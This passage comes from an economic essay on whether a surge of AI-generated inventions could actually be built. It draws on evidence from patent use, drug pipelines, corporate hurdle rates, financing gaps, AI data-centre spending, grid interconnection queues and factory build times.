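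The evidence from patents is also weaker than it looks. Stevens and Burley start with 100 inventions that employees submit to their firms, which lead to 37.5 US patents. Directors who manage inventions estimate that 5–10% of patents have at least marginal commercial potential. Stevens and Burley assume 8%, which leaves three patents from the original 100 inventions. At 5% there would be about two, and at 10% nearly four. These percentages are managers' estimates rather than a record of what happened to particular patents. They also count "defensive value" as commercial potential, so a patent that only hinders a competitor can qualify.

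The later rows matter more for a take-off, because most of the money goes into major developments. Only one in four of these succeeds. If a firm could tell in advance which ones would succeed, and had enough good candidates, it could produce up to four times as many successful products with the same development capacity. But the success rates Stevens and Burley reported had hardly changed in 40 years, so firms apparently either had not become much better at choosing or had used the improvement to attempt harder projects.

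Drug development has even more candidates. At the start of 2025 the data company Citeline counted almost 24,000 drugs in development worldwide. The FDA had approved 50 new drugs in 2024. If a drug spends six years in development on average, about 4,000 leave each year, or about 80 for each approval. That ratio is too high, because Citeline also counts drugs for other countries and drugs already on sale that companies are testing for a further use. A promising candidate has, on average, less than a one in five chance of reaching the market, and the chance varies a good deal between firms.

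### Why drug projects stop

Drug companies often say why they stopped a project, which makes their industry unusually informative. In *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2016, Richard Harrison counted the drugs that failed between 2013 and 2015, either in the later phases of human trials or when the company applied for approval. Companies gave a reason for 174 of them, citing a lack of efficacy in about half of those cases, safety in about a quarter, and commercial or strategic reasons in roughly a fifth.

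Companies stopped developing about three quarters of these drugs because tests had found something wrong with them. More money or factories would not have fixed these faults, although more trial capacity would have revealed them sooner. The remaining fifth may include good drugs that companies dropped in favour of other projects. It may also include weak ones, since it is easier to tell shareholders that a decision was "strategic" than that a drug was ineffective. A company's stated reasons are therefore not enough to show how many good drugs it has abandoned.

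The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma avoided this problem in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) by comparing two kinds of drug project that companies had bought from others: those that would have competed with a product the buyer already had, and those that would not. Buyers dropped the potential competitors more often, especially where the buyer faced little other competition or its own patents had many years to run. If only quality decided which projects continued, buyers should have dropped both kinds about equally often. The economists conservatively estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to end the project.

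This is much better evidence of good ideas going to waste than a company's own explanation, because it depends on what buyers did with comparable projects. But the amount of waste is modest, since the estimate is a share of acquisitions and most drug projects are never acquired. These projects also didn't stop because they lacked realisation capacity. A buyer that profits from a drug's absence would leave it undeveloped however cheap and quick development became, so competition authorities could do more than engineers to reduce this loss.

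### How many patents are in use

Patented inventions could form a more valuable backlog than raw ideas, because somebody has worked them out in detail and paid to protect them. The World Economic Forum puts the share of US patents in use at 5%, which would imply an enormous backlog. Surveys of inventors find a much higher share in use, though they cover other sets of patents.

*Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri and Mariani, 2007) reports on PatVal, the first large European survey. Owners had neither used nor licensed about 36% of the 9,017 patents it covered. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) analyses a second survey, of inventors in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States, about applications to the European Patent Office from 2003 to 2005. One in five inventors replied. The main results cover about 8,100 patents and pending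 applications from private firms.

| Group | In commercial use | Unused, filed to block competitors | Unused, idle for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Europe and Israel | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| United States | 64% | 24% | 13% |
| Japan | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Large firms | 56% | 30% | 14% |

"Commercial use" here means that the firm used the invention itself, sold or licensed the patent, or started a new company with it. In chemicals and pharmaceuticals, nearly half the patents were unused. A chemical firm often patents several substitutes for its main product but intends to sell only one, so it would be a mistake to count the others as products that people want but can't yet get.

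The surveys cannot show how many patents stay unused for good, because the inventors answered only four to eight years after the first filing. The middle column is also doubtful, because Torrisi and colleagues put an unused patent there if the inventor rated blocking competitors as an important reason for filing it, and the firm's plans could have changed after filing. Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016) found in *Win, lose or draw?* that such plans often change. A few years after filing, 59% of the patents that US firms had filed with a strong wish to pre-empt competitors were in commercial use, while 40% of those filed with a strong commercial motive were not.

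### The inventors' reasons

Walsh and colleagues therefore asked inventors why a patent was still unused. Their survey covered patents that firms had filed in the United States, Europe and Japan, 45% of which were unused four to seven years after the application. Inventors gave reasons for 625 unused patents and could choose more than one.

| Reason | Share of unused patents |
|---|---|
| The firm is still exploring commercial possibilities | 48% |
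| Blocking other firms | 35% |
| Technology or the market has changed | 30% |
| Stopping others from inventing around another patent | 24% |
| The firm has cut back that line of business | 21% |
| The firm uses the invention as a research tool | 18% |
| Nobody has the technology to apply it yet | 13% |
| A complementary technology is late | 10% |
| Potential licensees are not interested | 9% |
| A new line of business failed | 8% |
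| Low technical level | 7% |
| No capital to start a company | 6% |

On this evidence, blocking matters less than Torrisi and colleagues' figures suggest. Firms held 17% of all the patents at least partly to pre-empt competitors, and only 3% purely for that reason.

Inventors said that only 7% of the unused patents had a low technical level, but they were judging their own work. The 30% that went unused because technology or the market changed may matter more. Some of these were presumably good inventions when the firm filed the patent, but lost their value while they sat unused. This would happen more often in a surge of invention, because newer inventions would make the unused ones obsolete sooner. A count of unused inventions would then increasingly overstate how many are worth building.

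A surge in invention would also make some of the unused inventions usable. Up to 23% of the unused patents needed another technology that was missing or late, and faster invention might supply it. Lack of capital for a new company explains few cases, but the survey covers only patents from existing firms that could afford to file in three places, so it would miss many inventors with no money.

These answers allow a rough estimate of the backlog. Out of 100 such patents, 55 are in use and 45 are not. If all 45 were good inventions and somebody put them to use, the number in use would rise by 82%, as a one-time gain. But Walsh and colleagues classify 55% of unused patents as at least partly failed, for instance because the market changed or the firm cut back the business. Excluding those leaves about 20, which would raise the number in use by 36%. This excludes slightly too many, because another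 firm might want an invention whose owner has left the business.

The patent counts here give a backlog of 36 inventions for every 100 in use, compared with 20 in the example economy, so the example was not wildly wrong. The model deals in levels of technology rather than numbers of patents, however, and the counts leave out unpatented ideas. Still, a backlog of this size is little evidence that firms have many times as many good inventions waiting as they have in use.

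But a modest backlog does not show that firms could cope with a surge of inventions. It may only mean that firms have matched their research to their realisation capacity, since few would keep paying for inventions they had no prospect of using. A firm that can launch four products a year, for example, has little reason to develop 40. If machines made inventions almost free, firms would lose this reason to limit their research, and the backlog could grow quickly.

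### Poor ideas and neglected ones

Other evidence, including patent citations, supports the objection that most idle inventions are idle because they are poor. According to Gruner, a legal scholar, owners take years to realise that some of their patents are worthless. Yet from the start, other technologists rarely cite those patents in their own, while they often cite patents whose owners go on to pay the fees for the full term. This is fairly good evidence because the technologists have no stake in the owners' decisions, but it is not conclusive, since an invention that nobody builds also gets less attention.

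Torrisi and colleagues find a similar pattern. A patent is less likely to lie idle if its owner sought protection for the invention in many countries, which costs money and presumably means the owner had high hopes for it. But patents that later inventors cite across many fields are more likely to lie idle and less likely to be in commercial use. They suspect that such general inventions are expensive to adapt to each application. If so, some idle patents cover broad and possibly valuable inventions that still need costly development.

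In ECGI's *Patents that work for a living*, the finance researchers Jarrad Harford, Qiyang He and Buhui Qiu compared the wording of patents with the product announcements of US public companies from 2002 to 2022. They counted a patent as in use if its text was similar enough to the announcement of a new product. Companies that used a larger share of their recent patents launched more products the next year, about 30% more for a one-standard-deviation difference in use. They also gained market share and earned higher profits.

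Nearly all of the gain came from using patents whose estimated value was high when they were granted. Using low-value patents added little and was sometimes associated with worse results, so a programme to use every idle patent would waste much of its money. The finding also implies that a company loses something by leaving valuable patents unused, so the objection does not apply to the whole backlog. The measure of use is crude, though, because it relies on similar wording, which does not prove that a product contains the invention.

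Even a failed patent application does not necessarily mean that the invention failed. Petit and Van Pottelsberghe (2026), in *Why Patent Applications Fail*, studied 4,590 applications that inventors had filed simultaneously in Europe, Japan and the United States. They estimate that a third of those that did not lead to a patent were withdrawn for economic reasons. Such withdrawals were more common when another office had granted a patent on the same invention. In those cases the invention was evidently new enough to protect, but it might still have been a poor product, since patent offices don't check whether customers want an invention.

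The comparison of drug acquisitions is the most convincing evidence on whether ideas go unbuilt because of their quality or because of the owner's interest, but it covers only one kind of neglect in one industry. The reasons inventors give cover far more inventions but are less reliable. Stevens and Burley's ratio and the number of drugs in development cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

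### Ideas and firm growth since 1977

If firms already had more good inventions than they could use, additional inventions should benefit them less and less. Researchers can look for such a decline in four decades of American data.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort had risen substantially while growth had not. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They concluded that researchers have become less productive. But they measured researchers' output by things such as productivity growth and crop yields, which rise only when people use new ideas. A growing backlog of unused ideas would produce the same figures even if each researcher were finding as many ideas as ever.

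*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. It matches US patents to confidential Census Bureau records of private non-farm employers from 1977 to 2021. In these data, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

Patent counts measure the step from research to ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending went with 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s. The earlier impression of decline came partly from looking only at publicly listed companies, whose share of patents has been falling.

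To test whether ideas lead to growth, the paper compares firms over five-year periods. If a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The link is weaker in a version that tracks total sales and allows for changes in employment, but it shows no lasting decline there either. Patents account for just over a quarter of the patenting firms' sales growth from 1977 to 2017.

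This counts against the claim that extra inventions mostly join a queue. However, fast-growing firms may file more patents because they are growing, and Fort and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They also count patents whether or not anybody uses them, so they do not measure the backlog. A tripling in 40 years is less than 3% a year, slow enough for firms to hire engineers and build plants as their research grew. The result is therefore little evidence of what would happen if invention jumped tenfold within a few years.

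The "growth" that has become harder to find is the common component of firms' growth in sales per worker, after Fort and colleagues allow for each firm's patents, size and age. It rose until the early 1990s, then fell back to near its 1977–82 level by the end of the period. Part of the peak arose because the Census Bureau began to cover finance. In the breakdown of total sales, factors other than patents and employment reduced growth slightly after 2007.

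Fort and colleagues do not know what caused the decline. Firms may benefit less from each other's ideas than they used to. Large firms may have become better at keeping competitors away from their inventions, and Fort and colleagues cite *Killer Acquisitions* as an example of how this might happen. US firms have also moved much of their manufacturing abroad, where the Census does not record their sales.

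Goldschlag and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group think tank, apply the result to Amodei's "country of geniuses". They argue that a flood of machine-made ideas might not bring a productivity boom, because the main constraints are something other than a lack of ideas. The possible constraints they list include the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth of the labour force, and established firms that use political connections to protect themselves.

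Their conclusion goes somewhat further than the statistics support. In Fort and colleagues' equation, the common trend is a separate term that adds to or subtracts from growth. A negative trend lowers growth without changing the gain from each additional patent, whereas a weak link would reduce that gain. On this reading, a surge of ideas would still raise growth, though from a lower base.

Goldschlag and Ozimek's argument would be stronger if the trend reflects a slower spread of ideas between firms. Each firm would still use its own patented inventions about as well as before, but other firms would gain less from them. The economy as a whole would then get less from each invention, and that loss would appear in the common trend.

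## Money and the choice of what to build

Somebody has to pay for each invention that gets built. After a surge in invention, far more projects would compete for the same investors and managers. If money and attention didn't grow with the number of good ideas, most would wait, and the effect on the economy would depend on which ones people chose to build.

### Why firms turn down projects that should pay

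A company gets its money from lenders, who want interest, and from shareholders, who expect at least what a similar investment would earn them elsewhere. The average of these two returns, weighted by how much money each group supplies, is the company's cost of capital. Textbooks advise companies to fund every project they expect to earn more than this. In practice most set a higher *hurdle rate*, the minimum expected return they require to fund a project. A company with a cost of capital of 8% and a hurdle rate of 15% turns down a project it expects to earn 12%, although its shareholders would gain from it.

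Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, studied this gap using a survey they had sent to chief financial officers at 4,600 US companies in 2003. They received 127 replies. Most respondents named their company, so the economists could compare its hurdle rate with a cost of capital calculated from public financial data. Love (2017), in *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*, reports that the average hurdle rate was about 15% and the average cost of capital about 8%.

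The companies with plenty of cash and little debt had the highest hurdle rates, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the explanation. Companies that had trouble raising money added less to their cost of capital, while companies that said their organisation limited what they could take on added more than average. Jagannathan and Matsa conclude that companies run short of capable people before they run short of money. A good manager who takes charge of one project is not free for a better one that may turn up next year, so the company waits for the better one.

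Waiting is worth most when future projects vary widely in value, because the company can take the excellent ones and ignore the rest. *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, 2011), an earlier paper from the same survey, found that indicators of the value of waiting explain about 35% of the variation in hurdle rates, while the cost of capital explains only 10%. I would treat the exact percentages with caution, because fewer than 3% of the companies replied and the indicators are indirect. For example, sales growth per employee is used as a proxy for a shortage of managers.

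On this explanation, a company that expects much better inventions next year has a reason to raise its hurdle rate now and leave this year's good ones unbuilt. Its managers might therefore take on less at the start of a surge of invention than they could handle.

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses newer and much larger data, which make the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital look smaller. The team read 74,000 paragraphs from managers' calls with investors and analysts between 2002 and 2021. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while managers put their cost of capital at 8.4% on average. But many companies leave the cost of their headquarters out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. For the 15% of hurdle rates where the forecasts definitely included all such costs, the average was 11.5%. More than half of the gap may therefore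 come from how companies account for these costs. CFO (2017) reports a Duke University survey of 306 finance executives that also found a gap of three percentage points.

The two studies' findings partly agree, since headquarters costs include senior managers' time. They differ on companies that struggle to raise money, which have larger gaps than other companies in Gormsen and Huber's data but smaller gaps in the survey. Neither study provides much information about start-ups.

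Even a three-point gap between a company's hurdle rate and its cost of capital matters. In Gormsen and Huber's data, when the gap is one point larger, the company's investment rate over the following year is 0.8 points lower. Hurdle rates also change slowly. If a company's cost of capital falls by one point, its hurdle rate does not move, on average, within two years, and falls by only a quarter of a point within three to four. It takes more than ten years for nearly all of the change to come through. A lower cost of capital would therefore do little to speed up adoption in a take-off that lasted a few years. Better projects would do more, because one that promises a 30% return exceeds the hurdle rate anyway, but somebody has to be free to run it. Machines might do some of that management, as Amodei and Forethought expect, but Matsa points out that the chief executive and the finance chief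 still have to understand what is going on.

### The gap between laboratory and market

An inventor with a promising result and no company behind it may find the work too applied for a research grant and too uncertain for investors. Cohen (2026) argues for public grants in energy because private markets are thin, technical uncertainty is high and development times are long. These could equally be good reasons not to invest, so we need to find out whether the unfunded projects would have succeeded with money.

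Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, tested this using US Department of Energy competitions, in which officials rank small firms that apply for research grants. Firms just above the cut-off get a grant and those just below do not, but the two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so the grant is the likely cause of any later difference between them. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

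The first, smaller grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study. The grant also raised revenue, and it raised patents (weighted by how often later patents cite them) by at least 30%, according to the National Academies. The effects were stronger for firms with less access to money. Howell thinks the grant probably didn't work by showing investors that experts liked the firm.

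This is strong evidence that investors miss some projects worth funding. Still, out of 100 winners near the cut-off, 81 found no venture capital even with the grant, about ten would have found it anyway, and nine found it because of the grant.

Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the second, larger grant had almost no measurable effect. Almost 40% of the first grant's winners did not apply for the second, and Howell found signs that the weaker firms were more likely to apply. So the shortage of money that the programme could relieve was in the early stages, where small sums make a difference. We can learn little from her results about the hundreds of millions of dollars that a vaccine plant or a battery factory needs.

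Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), examined how the wait itself deters investors. They used cancer trials because the length of a trial depends heavily on the patients' condition. A trial can show quickly whether a drug for late-stage cancer helps patients live longer, but it takes much longer to test a drug for early-stage cancer, and longer still to test one that prevents cancer. They found that private research favours treatments with short trials, which they attribute to impatient firms and to the fixed length of patents, which usually keep running during the trial.

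Suppose that two drugs would each earn $100 million a year until a 20-year patent runs out, and that trials take three years for one and 13 for the other. Before costs, the drugs are worth the following amounts today:

| Discount rate | Three-year trial | 13-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $724 million | $191 million |
| 15% | $398 million | $68 million |

Even a patient firm would much prefer the first drug, and a 15% hurdle rate makes the difference larger. If the second drug also had 17 years of protected sales, it would be worth $335 million at an 8% discount rate, so the delay and the lost patent years both reduce the second drug's value.

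Trial length may not explain the whole pattern. Drugs for late-stage cancer are also cheaper to develop, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, though partly because their trials end sooner. Budish and his co-authors consider three remedies: letting trials measure outcomes other than death, subsidising slow research, and changing patents.

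Their finding means that slow realisation and scarce money can make each other worse. If a surge of new drugs lengthened the queue for trial sites, every drug in the queue would lose years of protected sales, and fewer would be worth funding. Conversely, a simulation that safely cut five years from a trial would make the medicine available sooner and investors more willing to fund it.

### Whether money follows a good return

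Some people think money could not hold back a take-off for long. The futurist Anders Sandberg listed possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including economic growth and the availability of investment. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answer the list point by point in their essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They start from the moment when a machine with human-level intelligence can understand its own design.

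Loosemore and Goertzel argue that once somebody had demonstrated such a machine, companies and governments would pay to develop it, even in a country with a stagnant economy such as Japan's. Governments would also fear that another country might develop it first, and might devote whole economies to the project, as America did on a smaller scale with Apollo. Meanwhile the machine would earn money by improving software and trading in financial markets. They conclude that the investment climate would "quickly become irrelevant".

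This is persuasive for one invention of obvious and enormous value, but much less so for thousands of good inventions that arrive together, because they would compete for the same money. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, explains that investors fund the best projects first and work down the list until the next one no longer pays enough to make them postpone spending. One brilliant invention absorbs only some of the money, and the rest still goes into projects with ordinary returns. To make the whole economy grow much faster, a technology has to raise the return on the worst project that still gets funded, so it has to be useful almost everywhere. If that happened, people would want to invest as much as they could, up to the limit of the world's total wealth.

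AI data centres are the best recent test of how much money one promising use can attract. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending that four companies plan for 2026. Their plans totalled at least $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by October ($220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta). The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

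The sums grew this fast without any proof that they would pay off, so Loosemore and Goertzel, if anything, understate how readily money can move. As the research on hurdle rates would predict, cash-rich companies had been waiting for a better opportunity and invested quickly when they thought they saw one.

To judge whether other uses lost out, one has to look at where the money came from. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report, compares the first nine months of 2025 and 2026 for the same four companies:

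| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 401.7 | 498.0 |
| Capital spending | 257.4 | 496.7 |
| Left over | 144.3 | 1.3 |

Capital spending rose by $239 billion. Higher earnings covered $96 billion of this. The other $143 billion came out of money previously left over for uses such as dividends, savings and share buybacks. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta spent over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

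The supply of money to these companies was therefore very elastic, but mostly because they could redirect it. Shareholders who would have received the $66 billion might have spent it or invested it in other firms. If they would have invested it, redirecting it was a kind of crowding out, although these figures do not show whether any other borrower paid more for loans or could not get them.

Cash from operations cannot finance a second doubling of spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. The combined market value of these three companies and Microsoft fell by almost $900 billion after they published their results.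 Investors were evidently no longer sure that the next project would be profitable. Even then, money was not always the tightest limit. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

An economy-wide surge would need much more money than four companies can redirect. In the backlog model, keeping up with invention meant raising spending on adoption from 2% of output to 26%. To free that much, people would have to consume less for a while or give up other investments. They might do so for high returns, and governments could take on some of the risk, as they did for Moderna. But the money would not necessarily go first to the inventions that most deserved it. An unknown laboratory with a better battery would have no record like Amazon's, which already had a growing business renting out computers.

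### Choosing ten projects out of a thousand

A firm that can build only ten projects still gains when it has more ideas to choose from. How much it gains depends on how the value of ideas varies. Suppose at first that the firm can rank its ideas perfectly and always builds the best ten.

If the value of ideas follows an exponential distribution, about one idea in seven is worth more than twice the average, but only one in 22,000 is worth more than ten times the average. If it follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, one in 164 is worth more than ten times the average, and doubling the minimum value an idea must exceed always cuts the number of ideas that qualify by a factor of 2.8.

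For *k* projects out of *n* ideas, the average value of the chosen projects, measured in average ideas, is approximately

$$1 + \ln\frac{n}{k} \quad \text{(exponential)} \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{1/1.5} \quad \text{(Pareto, exponent 1.5)}$$

When the number of ideas rises from 100 to 1,000, the exponential firm's average project goes from 3.3 to 5.6 times the value of an average idea, a factor of 1.7. The Pareto firm's average project goes from 4.6 to 21 times, a factor of about 4.6. Another tenfold increase in ideas would again multiply the Pareto firm's average by about 4.6, while adding only 2.3 times the value of an average idea to the exponential firm's.

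Real firms sometimes misrank ideas. One simple way to model this is to give each idea a score equal to its true value plus an error, with the errors varying as much as the values do. The firm then builds the ten highest-scoring ideas.

| Values and ranking | Average project from 100 ideas | Average project from 1,000 ideas | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, perfect ranking | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 times |
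| Exponential, with errors | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 times |
| Pareto, perfect ranking | 4.6 | 21 | 4.6 times |
| Pareto, with errors | 4.0 | 17 | 4.3 times |

The Pareto firm loses surprisingly little. About half of its ten projects are poor ideas that looked very good by chance, but the rest are among the very best, and the five best ideas are worth about four times as much as the next five. A venture capital fund can do well for the same reason, even if many of its companies fail.

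Errors do much more harm if they follow the Pareto distribution while the values are exponential, because the highest scores then belong mostly to ideas with extreme errors. The average chosen project is worth about 1.7 times an average idea when the firm chooses from 100 ideas, but only about 1.1 times when it chooses from 1,000, because more ideas give the firm more chances to find one that looks far better than it is. A firm might get into this position if machines became very good at writing convincing proposals while its tests stayed the same.

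The evidence on patents is closer to the Pareto case, since almost all of companies' gains came from using their most valuable patents, but it does not establish an exponent of 1.5. The example also assumes that every project takes the same share of the firm's capacity, but an idea worth a hundred times the average may need a hundred times the factory space. The firm could then build fewer of its best ideas, and its gain would be smaller.

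If the firm's capacity had grown with its ideas, it could have built the best 100 out of 1,000 and produced ten times as much value as before. With capacity for only ten, choosing well gives it 1.7 times as much in the exponential case and 4.6 times as much in the Pareto case, while choosing at random gives no improvement. Good selection therefore recovers about 8% of the additional value in the first case and 40% in the second. On these numbers, selection partly makes up for a limit on building, and it makes up for much more if a few inventions are worth far more than the rest.

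Choosing among ideas slows progress when ranking them uses up the scarce capacity. The firms Stevens and Burley studied mostly had to carry out their major developments to learn which would succeed, and three quarters failed. A firm in that position cannot rank 1,000 ideas in advance. It needs cheaper tests before it can make much use of them, and in medicine even a cheap test may take years.

Firms would also rank inventions by expected profit, which only roughly matches their value to everyone else. In the example of the two drugs, a firm with a 15% hurdle rate would rank the drug with the three-year trial first unless the other could earn almost six times as much a year. A drug that prevented a cancer could therefore be developed after several that treat its last stage, even if it would save more years of life than all of them combined.

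## How fast plants, grids and machines can be built

Once a firm has chosen its ten projects and found the money, it still has to build them. Having more good designs doesn't make concrete set faster, but concrete accounts for only a small part of the time it takes to build a plant.

### Measured times to build

Economists call the time between the decision to invest in a plant and its first output the *time to build*. *The Facts About Time* (Brooks, 2000) collected build times from newspaper and trade journal articles about new plants. Construction took around two years in most industries. Bigger projects generally took no longer than small ones, booms and recessions made no difference, and only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their plants.

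The finding about size suggests that an economy could add much more capacity in the same two years, which would favour a fast take-off. However, these firms were not all trying to expand at once. If every industry tripled its building in the same year, they would compete for the same cranes, electricians and transformers, and projects would probably take longer than two years.

Projects vary widely in how long they take. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first of four essays by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. The AI company xAI says it had its first large data centre in Memphis running after 122 days, though in an existing factory building. TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the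 start of construction to volume production. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. The SunZia power line in New Mexico and Arizona spent about 17 years in planning and permitting before construction began in 2023.

Firms have some control over these times. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, used records of individual projects in India and found that firms choose how fast to build and can pay to finish sooner when demand picks up. This seems to conflict with Brooks's finding that booms make no difference to build times. Both could be right if firms try to build faster in a boom but busier builders and suppliers slow them down.

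### Two thousand gigawatts in a queue

In the United States, anyone who wants to connect a large power plant or battery to the grid must first apply. The grid operator then studies whether the network can carry the extra power and what upgrades it would need. The applications are public, so the queue of them is one of the few backlogs with an annual count.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest count, published in July 2026, found 2,061 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage waiting in the queue, according to the American Public Power Association. That was 10% less than a year before and down from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The queued projects use familiar technology, mostly solar farms and batteries, so the queue measures how fast a country can build things it already knows how to build.

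Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn, and the rest was undecided. If today's queue fares the same way, about 270 of the 2,061 gigawatts will get built, or about 515 if every undecided project also succeeds. Besides applying, a project needs land, permits, equipment, finance and a buyer for the power. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing an agreement with the grid operator. Brooks's figure of 9% is so much lower presumably because companies settle most of these matters before announcing a plant, while power developers join the queue before settling them.

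For projects that do succeed, the median time from application to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time to commercial operation was over five. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, compared with 20 months in 2005. The extra time must come mainly from procedure, crowding, and a network with too little room for new plants, because solar farms did not become three times harder to assemble in those 20 years.

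A change of procedure seems to have shortened the wait for a grid connection quickly. In 2023 the federal regulator ordered reforms, and some operators now study projects in groups instead of strictly in order of arrival. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that projects which began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025. Projects that withdrew also did so sooner, after 21 months in the queue compared with 40 months in 2024. Grid operators have also begun to use AI software for the studies, which could shorten the wait further, although any power lines the studies recommend must still be built.

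### Which delays people choose

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* distinguishes the time it takes to make something from the time a customer waits for it. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one because manufacturers have so many orders. The table extends this distinction to five kinds of delay.

| Kind of delay | Example | What sets it | What more intelligence could do |
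|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Over three years from grid application to agreement | Governments, grid operators, neighbours | Speed up studies and paperwork |
| Finance | A power plant waits for a buyer before it can borrow | Investors and lenders | Predict more reliably which projects will pay |
| Labour | A site has too few electricians, or works one shift a day | Firms and the supply of skilled people | Guide less skilled workers; later, run robots day and night |
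| Materials and equipment | Years of waiting for a three-month transformer | Manufacturers' past decisions about capacity | Redesign around the scarce part; run existing factories harder |
| Physics and biology | Two weeks for precast concrete to cure, 90 days to process an advanced chip, 30–60 days to grow cells for some drugs | Nature, once somebody has picked the method | Find a different method |

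Delays from permits and financing are choices, in the sense that a decision could end them tomorrow. They can still be useful, since a permit review can prevent a flood and a cautious lender can prevent a useless factory. Labour shortages are partly a choice, because a firm can pay for night shifts but cannot train an electrician in a week. Equipment shortages result from choices that manufacturers made years ago and can reverse only by building more factories.

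The delays that nobody chooses are surprisingly short, lasting days or months. They add up when one has to follow another, and a chip factory needs a long period of adjustment after the building is complete. But they account for only a small part of the two years that a typical plant takes, and even less of the 17 years that the SunZia line took. This supports the second view, that clever machines could shorten construction a good deal. It also shows how much depends on governments, because Part 3 assumes that advanced AI removes regulatory time entirely and speeds up physical work to the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. Even if better software did most of a permit application, a government would still have to grant the permit.

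Cheap skilled labour might loosen the limits on equipment more than one would expect. In a forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer gives the example of hospital MRI scanners, which often cost over $1 million. Much of the price pays for specialised machinery that manufacturers produce in small numbers, using a great deal of skilled work. If skilled work became nearly free, such equipment could become much cheaper even if it contained just as much metal. The engineer got the cost breakdown from an AI model and does not trust the details, so the example is only suggestive.

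### The fastest expansions on record

The same post gives two past rates of physical expansion. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its fastest, a rate that would double it in five and a half years. China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, which would double it in just over five years.

The usual example of a faster build-up is American production in the Second World War. US factories made a few thousand military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so aircraft production doubled roughly once a year. The output of the whole economy grew by only about 70% over those four years, or 14% a year.

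South Korea and China adopted technology that other countries had already proved, saved a large share of their income, and moved millions of people from farms to factories and building sites. The United States still had idle workers and machines after the Depression. The government paid for many of the new plants, car makers switched to aircraft and tanks, and civilians went without new cars. So a country can double its output of one urgent product every year if it gives up other things, but the record for doubling a large economy or a national power system is closer to five years.

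All three countries also drew on a limited reserve of workers. In South Korea, these were farmers, who could move to the cities only once.

### Factories that build factories

Machines that do physical work would be workers that factories can make. Forethought treats the resulting "industrial explosion" separately from an explosion in technology. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea most fully in their essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which has three stages:

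1. AI systems direct human workers, who become much more productive as a result. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology, the stock of robots and factories could then copy itself about once a year.
3. Nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things almost atom by atom, could eventually copy itself within days or weeks.

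They expect doubling times to fall between these stages because of learning curves. In many industries, cost drops by a roughly constant percentage each time total past production doubles. A cleverer manufacturer might learn ten times as much from each robot. It would then reach a given cost sooner, after building a tenth as many robots, but each further doubling of production would still cut cost by the same percentage.

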